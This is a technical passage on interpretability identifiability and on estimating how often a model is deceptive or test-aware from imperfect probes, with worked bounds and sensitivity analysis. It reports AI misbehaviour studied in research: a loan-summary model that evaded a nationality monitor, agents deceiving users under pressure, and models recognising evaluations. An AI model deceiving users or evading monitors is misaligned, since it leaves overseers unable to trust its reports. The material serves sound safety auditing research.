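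Some geometric claims are therefore claims about behaviour. Researchers have often noticed that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the part of the space that affects the output, this is true exactly when the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" are the same multiple of the log odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can test that. In the rest of the space, these differences can be parallel in one model and not in another with the same outputs. Researchers still keep finding parallel vectors in the full space, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that training may be more likely to produce some of the equivalent models than others.

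*All or None* shows that among models with the same next-token probabilities, either all have a linear rule that predicts the model's answer to a given question about a text, or none do. For example, the rule might use the activations for a text to predict how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. The result applies to rules that use only the part of the activations that affects the output.

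These guarantees cover only the last layer, but researchers usually steer models at a middle layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that, after the best linear map, the models' activations matched much better at the last layer than at three earlier layers.

The guarantees also require identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can be arbitrarily close by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, and still have dissimilar representations. Rare tokens could cause this. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the divergence is only about 0.000006. But the proof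 above uses log ratios, and the token's log odds differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance for which closeness does imply similar representations.

### When sparsity singles out a dictionary

Sparsity, the assumption that each input involves only a few features, can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose most inputs are formal or polite but not both. Their activations then lie along two lines, and only directions along those lines can describe each input with a single active feature. Using $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ instead takes two active features per input. Choosing the sparsest description therefore leaves only the order, scale and sign of the features undetermined. If every input were formal and polite in varying amounts, the activations would fill the plane and sparsity wouldn't help.

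Sparse autoencoders use more directions than the activations have dimensions, so one activation can have several codes (lists of feature weights) even with a fixed dictionary of directions. With the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, the activation $(1,1)$ can be written as one unit of each of the first two or as about 1.41 units of the third.

How easily this happens depends on the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest cosine between any two of its directions, ignoring sign. A standard result in signal processing is that a code with $k$ active features is the only one that sparse if

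$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 directions on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 40 features active at a time. At most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions. With 4,096, the coherence must be at least 0.033, so the result guarantees uniqueness for at most 15 active features. Codes with 40 active features might still be unique in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case. But Barez and colleagues expect high coherence to be unavoidable in language models, since the models' features are correlated.

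*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the whole dictionary is approximately unique. Each input must use only a few features, with positive weights that aren't too small on average. The directions must be nearly perpendicular, and no two features can occur together often. Even under these conditions, another valid dictionary may split a feature into several finer ones, for instance replacing "bank" with "investment bank" and "river bank". A larger dictionary allows more of these splits, so the list of features depends on the size the analyst chose.

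The condition on features occurring together is hard to meet. With $n$ features, any other given feature must be present in well below $1/\sqrt{n}$ of one feature's occurrences, which is 1% for 10,000 features. In simulations by Chen, Sheen and colleagues with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached the threshold of about 6%. In language, many pairs of concepts occur together far more often than the condition allows. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S.

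Training for sparsity can select the wrong dictionary, as in an example Barez and colleagues use to explain "feature absorption". Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for everything else about "short", so that the activation on "short" is $s + t$. A dictionary with $s$ and $t$ needs two active features, but one with $s$ and $s+t$ needs only one. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, and training selects the second because it is sparser. The "starts with S" feature then stays off when the model reads "short". An auditor who relied on that feature to find words starting with S would miss "short", even though a linear probe could still detect that it starts with S.

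### Two theorems about sparse autoencoders

Chen, Sheen and colleagues also proved that a training algorithm can find the true features under certain conditions. For each feature, after a fixed number of steps, at least one of the autoencoder's neurons points almost exactly in that feature's direction. The proof assumes that the autoencoder has enough neurons, that the feature directions are random, and that the features occur about equally often and are strong enough when they occur. The algorithm is also simpler than the one they use in practice. It trains only the neurons' weights and makes each neuron's contribution to the output so small that the neurons learn independently.

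The theorem assumes that the data consist of sparse features, so it can't show that a language model's activations do. The researchers retrained autoencoders on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with different random seeds and checked how many of the most strongly or distinctively activated neurons reappeared in every run. The practical version of their algorithm was more consistent than TopK, the standard method that keeps a fixed number of features active, but in three of the four comparisons it was less consistent than an older method that penalises large activations.

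Without assuming that true features exist, Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. A stable dictionary isn't enough to meet this definition. They proved that for some dictionaries, any encoder (the part of an autoencoder that computes the codes) has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but sometimes activates different features.

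Their positive result requires a dictionary $D$ that roughly preserves lengths. For any code $u$ that uses only features active on one or other of two observed inputs,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert u\rVert^2 \le \lVert Du\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose two such codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct an activation to within a distance $e$. Then $Dz$ and $Dz'$ are at most $2e$ apart, so

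$$\lVert z-z'\rVert \le \frac{2e}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

If reconstruction is perfect, the codes are identical. The theorem extends this to separately trained dictionaries, provided the features occur in varied enough combinations. The S-word example does not meet this requirement, because any two inputs that share "short" also share "starts with S".

The bound is loose for the errors real autoencoders make. With activations scaled to length 1, the standard TopK autoencoder for Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, so $e$ is typically about 0.41. Even with $\delta = 0$, two codes could be about 0.8 apart, which is almost the length of the codes themselves.

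Nelson and colleagues also measured stability by retraining each autoencoder and pairing the most similar directions. They tested three changes to TopK, each added to the one before: allowing negative weights, training the dictionary to preserve lengths, and using a more powerful encoder. The last column gives their overlap measure as a count.

| Autoencoder for Pythia-160M | Mean squared error | Mean cosine of paired directions | Active features in common, of 40 |
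|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | About 23 |
| + negative weights | 0.177 | 0.87 | About 31 |
| + length preservation | 0.179 | 0.86 | About 28 |
| + more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | About 22 |

The full version was almost perfectly stable on artificial data built from a known random dictionary, with a mean cosine of 0.999. On Pythia, it had the lowest error but the least stable dictionary. The simplest change, allowing negative weights, helped stability most. So a method's success on data with true sparse features is poor evidence that it will be stable on a language model.

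Barez and colleagues, citing work by Paulo and Belrose, report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable between runs, while rare or context-specific ones vary. This variation complicates the work of auditors looking for rare behaviours.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour, such as making it more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a unique steering vector. A small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the model's logits (the scores that it converts into probabilities) by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each activation. Adding a direction $v_0$ from the null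 space of $J$, where $Jv_0 = 0$, to $v$ leaves this approximate change the same.

Suppose the output depends only on the first of two activations. Then the steering vectors $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ have the same effect, although the cosine between them is −0.6. More generally, a steering vector's effect determines only the part of the vector outside the null space. Let $q$ be the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the null space. Any other vector with the same length and effect has a cosine with it between $1-2q$ and 1. These bounds are sharp under the linear approximation, and every value in between occurs if the null space has at least two dimensions. In the example, $q$ is 0.8, which gives the lower bound of −0.6.

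The argument is valid, but $J$ may have no exact null space in a real model, because it has a row for every vocabulary token and a column for every activation dimension, and so has far more rows than columns. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may also have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts instead of computing $J$, and found about 60 significant directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. (They put the rest at about 94% and 86% of the space, but their counts give about 99% and 93%.) They treat the remaining directions as having no effect on the output, but acknowledge that they haven't verified this. A direction in which activations never vary on their own may still have a large effect when someone pushes them along it. And if each prompt contributes one activation vector, 200 prompts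 can reveal at most 199 directions in any network.

In their main experiment, they added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, and used classifiers to score the resulting text for traits such as formality and sentiment. They report Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors, $d$ was between 0.06 and 0.19. In a separate test, they compared prompts like those used to find the steering vector with prompts on new topics and in new genres. On the familiar kind of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier scores for those traits, but more noise makes $d$ smaller for a given difference between averages.

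Adding one of these random vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had, so the random vectors were not in the null space, where a vector wouldn't have moved the logits at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further. We would expect this even if every direction mattered equally, because replacement removes one vector and adds another. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, the resulting change is 1.41 times as long as either vector, so under that assumption we would expect adding a single vector to move the logits about 0.71 times as far as replacement does. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68.

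Two methods of finding a steering vector for sentiment in Llama produced vectors with a cosine of −0.54, yet the vectors' effects on sentiment differed by only $d = 0.19$. One method takes the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts, and the other takes the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The vectors could share a component that affects sentiment and have larger, opposite components that don't, like $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ if only the first coordinate affects sentiment. Alternatively, neither vector may have had much effect.

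To tell these apart, we need to know how much steering changed sentiment compared with no steering. The paper says steering reliably worked but gives no $d$ for that comparison. If the first vector raised sentiment by 1 standard deviation, the second raised it by 0.81 or 1.19, and the two are nearly interchangeable. If the first raised it by only 0.2, the second raised it by 0.01 or 0.39, so the second might do almost nothing. The paper also doesn't report the length of the activations, so it is hard to judge whether a random vector of length 1 is a large or tiny change.

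The vectors may have only weak effects. A principal component has no natural sign, so the method could just as well return the opposite vector, which would have the opposite effect for small pushes. If the vectors were powerful and some had the wrong sign, a few of the ten comparisons across traits and models should show large differences, but the largest was 0.25. Unless the researchers chose the signs some other way, this result fits weak steering better than a large family of equally powerful vectors. The experiments don't establish how large the family is, but an auditor with the weights could compute $J$ to find out.

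### Reporting a family instead of a direction

An auditor can report a family of alternatives by stating what counts as equally good and then describing all the alternatives found that meet that standard. For a steering vector, the standard could be the same length and at least 95% of the original effect. The auditor then searches for the vector that meets this standard but is least similar to the original, and reports the cosine similarity between the two.

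The share of a dictionary's features that recur is more informative than their average similarity. In the standard Pythia autoencoder, the paired directions had a mean cosine of 0.81. That mean could come from every pair being at 0.81, with no feature having a counterpart at 0.9 or more, or from 90% of the pairs being at 0.9 and the rest at 0. From the mean alone, the share of features that recur with a cosine of at least 0.9 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

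Here is how such a report might look, with invented numbers:

| Single-answer report | Bounded report |
|---|---|
| This direction represents refusal | We found six directions whose removal lowers the refusal rate by 38 to 42 points. The cosines between them range from 0.31 to 0.88 |
| This feature detects requests about pathogens | The feature has a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.9 in 7 of 10 retrained dictionaries. Those counterparts are active on 61% to 83% of the test requests |
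| The layer has 4,096 features | 38% of the features recur in all ten dictionaries |

The directions in the first row differ greatly but have nearly the same effects, so the ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to lower the refusal rate. In the second row, the auditor misses either 17% or 39% of the requests, depending on the choice of dictionary.

As with circuits, these ranges cover only what the auditor found, and further searching can widen them. Even a feature that recurs in every dictionary may be misleading. Training tends to produce a dictionary in which the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short", so that error could appear in every run.

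## Bounding how often a model is in a given state when the detector is imperfect

Auditors may want to know how often a model is in a given state, such as deceiving a user or recognising that it is being tested. They can run a probe for that state on every conversation and count the flags. The share flagged is an unreliable estimate by itself, because a probe for deception, for example, misses some deceptive conversations and flags some honest ones. A short calculation corrects for these errors if the auditors know both error rates, and gives bounds on the true share if they know the rates only roughly.

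The estimand is the prevalence $\pi$, the share of conversations in which the model is deceptive. Let $r$ be the probe's recall, the share of deceptive conversations that it flags, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of honest conversations that it flags. The share of all conversations flagged, $q$, is then

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose the probe flags 3% of conversations, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%. The prevalence is 0.02/0.49, or about 4.1%. In 10,000 conversations, about 408 are deceptive, and the probe flags 204 of them. It also flags 96 of the 9,592 honest ones.

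Now suppose the auditor knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1% and that recall is between 30% and 95%. For a given flag rate, raising either error rate in the formula lowers the prevalence, so the extremes are at the corners:

| | Recall 30% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate 0.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| False positive rate 1% | 6.9% | 2.1% |

The prevalence is between 2.1% and 8.5%. Most of the width comes from not knowing the recall.

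The upper bound rises quickly as the lowest possible recall falls. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it is 26% if recall could be as low as 10%, and 56% if recall could be as low as 5%. At a recall of 3% it reaches 100%, because every conversation could be deceptive and the probe could be catching 3% of them. Recall can't be lower than that, since the probe would then flag less than 3% of conversations whatever the prevalence. The lower bound doesn't depend on a lower limit on recall. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of at most 1% implies that the model was deceptive in at least 2% of conversations.

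### When the bounds hold

The bounds of 2.1% and 8.5% depend on four conditions:

- The probe's true error rates on these conversations lie within the stated ranges. Rates measured on other conversations have to carry over.
- Recall is higher than the false positive rate. If the two were equal, the probe would flag the same share of conversations at any prevalence, and the flags would carry no information about it.
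- The flag rate is at least as high as the largest false positive rate in the range and no higher than the smallest recall. If false positives could be as high as 4%, they could account for all the flags, and the lower bound would be zero.
- The flag rate and both error rates count the same thing, such as whole conversations or single turns.

The bounds are sharp if every combination of error rates in the ranges is possible. Given the observed 3%, each combination implies exactly one prevalence, and together the combinations cover every value from 2.1% to 8.5%.

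If recall and the false positive rate are linked, the range can be narrower. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, studies a case where the uncertainty comes from unreliable labels in the study that measured the two rates. The number of flags in that study is fixed, so if more of them were correct, fewer were false alarms, and high recall goes with a low false positive rate. If the auditor's two ranges were linked like this, only the combinations between 2.6% and 6.9% in the table would remain. But if the probe's scores run higher on real conversations than on test ones, recall and the false positive rate rise together, and the range is still 2.1% to 8.5%.

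The calculation so far ignores sampling error, which can be large when flags are rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which a separate study had estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. An auditor also has to estimate a probe's false positive rate from a sample. If the rate is 0.75%, it takes about 4,600 honest conversations to establish with 95% confidence that it is between 0.5% and 1%.

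### Where the method comes from

The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. Econometricians turned it into bounds during the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew the tests' error rates precisely and most people hadn't taken a test.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, bounded the share of people infected by 6 April 2020 at 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois and 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy. They started from the share of people with a negative result who were infected, rather than from recall, and assumed it was between 10% and 40%. They also assumed that every positive result was correct and that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones.

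In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) objects mainly to the assumption about negative results, because it determines much of the answer before any data come in. Even if no test had come back positive, the upper bound would still have been 40%. Stoye instead starts from a range for recall, which doesn't restrict prevalence by itself, and derives sharp bounds. That version assumes no false positives, but Stoye notes that the Rogan-Gladen formula extends it to tests that produce some. Starting from recall also seems right for a probe, because an auditor who assumed that 10% to 40% of unflagged conversations were deceptive would mostly be reporting that assumption.

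An auditor who ran the probe on only some conversations would have to widen the range for how often the model is in the state, as with missing labels. Pandemic surveys face the same problem with people who never took a test.

### Why recall is hard to learn

To measure recall, the auditor needs conversations in which the model was certainly deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the necessary examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They describe three ways an apparent example can turn out to be something else.

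Researchers trained one model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or simply acquired a habit.

An apparent lie may be role-play. One scenario in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent and has the President ask about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also narrated its posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers or engineers.

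The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. Gemini was hard to convince otherwise after reading a prompt that identified it as Qwen, a different model. Its false statements about its identity may therefore have been sincere, in whatever sense a model can be.

A probe that catches 95% of role-played lies could catch a much smaller or slightly larger share of strategic lies, so 95% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on its recall for strategic lies. Role-played lies can still be useful if strategic lies produce similar activations, but checking that requires examples of strategic lies.

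One workaround is to count a conversation as deceptive if the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete, because it labels all unwritten deception as honest. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the cases in which the model writes down its intention, and these make up half of all deceptive cases. Its recall on the other half could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its overall recall is between 45% and 95%. If the model wrote down its intention in only a tenth of deceptive cases, the range would be 9% to 99%.

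Another workaround is to have a language model judge the transcripts, but the probe's measured error rates then depend on the judge's errors. In an example adapted from Obradović, 500 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, the judge mislabels 10% of each kind, and the probe disagrees with 10% of the judge's labels of each kind. The probe appears to have a recall of 90%. If the probe is right in all 100 disagreements, its true recall is 100%. If the judge is right in all of them, the probe has repeated all 100 of the judge's mistakes, and its true recall is 80%.

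Obradović also considers tests that repeat the reference's errors at least half the time. This assumption narrows the range in the example to 80% to 90%, so the probe is no better than it appears. The assumption is plausible for a probe trained on the same judge's labels. Errors in the reference mattered for a popular COVID-19 antigen test, which appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with laboratory PCR tests. If those PCR tests caught only 90% of infections and gave no false positives, the antigen test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

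Real examples may also be very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonesty with 1 to 10 positive examples. The probes did better with many negative examples than with equal numbers of positives and negatives. For spam, adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse.

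This is encouraging for training probes, but measuring their recall takes more examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim evaluated theirs on test sets with as many positives as negatives, which an auditor with three confirmed cases wouldn't have. If a probe caught three out of three, its recall could still be as low as 37%, since a probe with that recall would catch all three about 5% of the time. Tyagi and Heimersheim's dishonesty examples also come from MASK, so the doubts about role-play apply to them.

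### What published probes achieve

Most papers report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC is little use in the prevalence formula, which uses the recall at a single threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.979 is compatible with any recall from 0 to about 99%. The recall would be 0 if the highest-scoring 2.1% of honest conversations all scored above every deceptive one.

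That figure of 0.979 comes from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, who also report recall. They gave nine language models everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and put them under pressure, for example with a message from someone in authority or a corrupted file. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with what it had actually done. (The judge reached no verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs. Counting these as missing labels puts that model's deception rate between 1.5% and 16.6%, compared with the 1.7% reported, even if every verdict was correct.)

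The team then trained probes on the judge's labels and tested them on transcripts from Gemini. For outright false claims, the probe's recall was 18.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and 100% at 5%. The 18.9% is 7 of 37 positive transcripts, with a sampling interval of about 10% to 34%. In the worked example, lowering the smallest possible recall from 30% to 18.9% would raise the upper bound on prevalence from 8.5% to 13.6%.

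These numbers can't go straight into the formula, however, because recall is per transcript and the false positive rate is per turn. The runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If every honest run had 16 turns and the probe falsely flagged 1% of those turns, it would flag between 1% and 16% of honest runs, depending on whether the false flags were concentrated in a few runs or spread out. At the threshold with 100% recall, the range would be 5% to 80%.

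Other results suggest that recall depends heavily on the kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, though their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is reachable when the type is known in advance. If real cases are a mixture of the tested types, and recall on each type carries over to them, a probe's overall recall is an average of its recalls on those types and must lie between the lowest and the highest. Recall on an untested type could fall outside that range.

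*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests three probe designs by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the five tests gave the model a persona with false beliefs. In the other three, true answers tended to be the less likely text, to contradict the persona's beliefs, or to disobey an instruction. Each design's best AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.96, but their worst were 0.39, 0.17 and 0. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranked every pair of examples in the wrong order. On data like that, recall can fall below the false positive rate, which breaks the second condition for the bounds.

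Probes for test awareness have a more basic problem with their labels, which usually describe the prompt rather than the model's state. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the "test" prompts come from benchmarks such as GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and the "deployment" prompts come from real chats. Probes distinguished the two in all six models, with peak AUROCs above 0.7. But a probe could do that by detecting prompts that look like maths problems, and a model may process a benchmark question without representing it as a test.

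In the same study, a judge model checked the models' outputs for signs that they knew they were being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of outputs, and its scores hardly correlated with the probe's. These two measures alone can't show whether the models often recognised tests without mentioning it or the probe was mostly detecting something else.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) again labels each prompt by whether it belongs to testing or deployment. It uses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, on the same dataset used for evaluation. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but it tends to overestimate J, which is also the denominator of the prevalence formula. An auditor who took the error rates from that dataset could overestimate or underestimate prevalence, because overstating recall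 lowers the estimate and understating the false positive rate raises it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to have the trait under study, which gives the researchers a better label. The model emits a marker, and the researchers test whether probes can predict it from activations just before the model starts to reason. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its result was compatible with chance on two of them. Four probes built by contrasting pairs of prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, although one of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark. These results don't justify any useful lower limit on recall, so an auditor's upper bound on prevalence is close to 100%.

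### Decodable, computed or used

A probe with known error rates still leaves open what it has detected. There are three claims an auditor might make about a state such as deception:

- It is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations.
- The model computes it, meaning that the network's trained layers add information about it that wasn't already easy to read off the input.
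- The model uses it, meaning that changing this information changes what the model does.

Decodability can be enough to estimate how often a model is in a given state, just as a blood test can count infections by detecting antibodies, which don't cause the disease. But the test's error rates change whenever the relationship between the antibodies and the disease changes. Similarly, a probe that detects words typical of lying may work well on one set of conversations and badly on the next. Evidence about what the model computes and uses helps the auditor judge whether the probe's error rates will hold on new conversations.

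To check whether a network computes something, researchers can train the same probe on copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ of $B$ random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests of this kind, each with 100 copies, so the smallest possible p-value in each is about 0.01.

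| What the probe predicts | Network | What the copies randomise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | BERT | All weights | No layer is distinguishable from the random copies |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Everything after the embeddings | The final layers clearly beat the random copies |

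In the sentiment test, the trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so the result is only weak evidence that BERT computes nothing about sentiment. It mainly shows that beating chance, as every trained layer did, is too easy a standard.

Part of speech is easy to decode from random copies because many words are almost always the same part of speech. A random network scrambles the input but usually keeps different words distinguishable, so a probe can learn which part of speech goes with each word. The layers that failed the test therefore still contain information about parts of speech, but the test gives no evidence that training put it there.

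In the geography test, the random copies keep the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer. A probe on these alone explains about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, so much of the "world map" that a probe finds in this model is already in the embeddings. Passing them through random layers reduces the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers do slightly better, and the gap at the last layer is about 25 standard deviations of the random copies' results. This is overwhelming evidence that the trained layers add something, but they add only a modest amount.

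A deception probe could go through the same test. If a probe trained on a network with random layers flagged nearly the same conversations, the original probe would probably be relying on the wording. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead compares its 480 test-awareness probes, built from six datasets and 80 layers, with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens and with random directions in the same layer. The simple rules are a useful check, but random directions are easy to beat because, unlike a probe trained on a random network, they aren't fitted to the labels.

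*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* comes closer to a randomised-network control by comparing stages of training. In the Olmo 3 models, test and deployment prompts were already linearly separable in the base model, before any training to act as an assistant, so the separation doesn't depend on that training. It could reflect a concept of being tested that the base model learned from its training text, or just a difference between maths problems and chat.

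In the same study, adding the probe's direction to the activations made the models talk more about being evaluated, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the judge's 0-to-3 scale. So activations along that direction can affect what a model says, but this doesn't show whether they do so when nothing is added. A more direct experiment would remove the direction while the model works on real test prompts and check whether it starts to behave as it does in deployment.

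## How far an assumption can fail before the conclusion does

In the transcript example, the share of misleading conversations is 5% if the unlabelled transcripts resemble the labelled ones, and anywhere from 4% to 24% with no assumption about them. Few auditors would believe either that the two groups are exactly alike or that every unlabelled transcript is misleading. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases between these extremes. The analyst chooses a sensitivity parameter, which is a number that measures how badly an assumption fails, and calculates the bounds for each of its values.

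One popular choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. Reviewers labelled 80% of the transcripts, so the odds that they labelled any given one are 4 to 1. The model lets these odds depend on whether the transcript is misleading, but only by a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{P(d=1\mid y)\,/\,P(d=0\mid y)}{P(d=1)\,/\,P(d=0)} \;\le\; \Lambda,$$

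where $d = 1$ for a labelled transcript and $y = 1$ for a misleading one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the general version, which compares cases with the same observed characteristics.

Labelled misleading transcripts make up 4% of the total. If the odds of labelling a misleading transcript are as low as $4/\Lambda$, unlabelled misleading ones add another $\Lambda$%, and if the odds are as high as $4\Lambda$, they add only $1/\Lambda$%. (The upper formula works for $\Lambda$ up to 19, after which the bound levels off towards 24%.)

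| $\Lambda$ | Share of misleading transcripts |
|---|---|
| 1 (the two groups are alike) | 5% |
| 2 | 4.5% to 6% |
| 6 | 4.2% to 10% |
| 19 | 4.1% to 23% |
| No limit | 4% to 24% |

Suppose the auditor wants to report that at most 10% of the transcripts are misleading. This follows for any $\Lambda$ up to 6, so 6 is the breakdown value of the claim. At that value, reviewers would have labelled only 40% of the misleading transcripts, compared with 80% overall. That seems unlikely if they worked in random order until the money ran out, but quite possible if they skipped the transcripts that were hardest to judge.

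The analyst can also combine a sensitivity parameter with other assumptions. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) reports that adding an instrumental variable, like the lottery for places on the training course, narrowed the confidence sets in numerical experiments.

### Hidden causes

An older parameter, Rosenbaum's $\Gamma$, compares two individuals with each other. It limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two people who look the same on everything the researcher observed:

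$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds of treatment for person } i}{\text{odds of treatment for person } j} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

The standard example is a 1964 study by Hammond, which matched 36,975 heavy smokers to similar nonsmokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and nothing hidden influenced who smoked, we would expect it to be the smoker in about 61. A hidden cause of strength $\Gamma$ could raise the chance that the man who died was the smoker to at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. With $\Gamma = 5$, that chance is 5/6, and the expected number is about 102. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) gives a 3% probability of 110 or more in that case. With $\Gamma = 6$, the probability is 10%. At the usual 5% threshold, the breakdown value is therefore between 5 and 6.

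A hidden trait could produce $\Gamma = 5$ by multiplying both the odds of smoking and the odds of dying from lung cancer by 9.9. The calculation is also pessimistic. One early suggestion was that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes all 122 men who died carried the gene and none of their 122 matched partners did, although some pairs would surely contain two carriers or none. The marginal sensitivity model has attracted similar criticism, because a single extreme group can determine its parameter. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average departure instead.

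$\Gamma$ is of little use to researchers who overwrite activations themselves, because no hidden cause influences which runs get the intervention. It would matter to an auditor who has only logs and compares conversations where a feature happened to be active with similar ones where it wasn't.

For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value condenses the analysis into one percentage. It is the share of the remaining variation, in both the treatment and the outcome, that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimated effect to zero. The formula needs only the estimate's $t$-value and degrees of freedom, which most regression tables report:

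$$\mathrm{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}}.$$

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's software tutorial, *sensemakr*, applies this to a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur. Refugees whom attackers had injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace. With $t = 4.18$ and 783 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13.9%, or 7.6% if the effect must also stay statistically significant.

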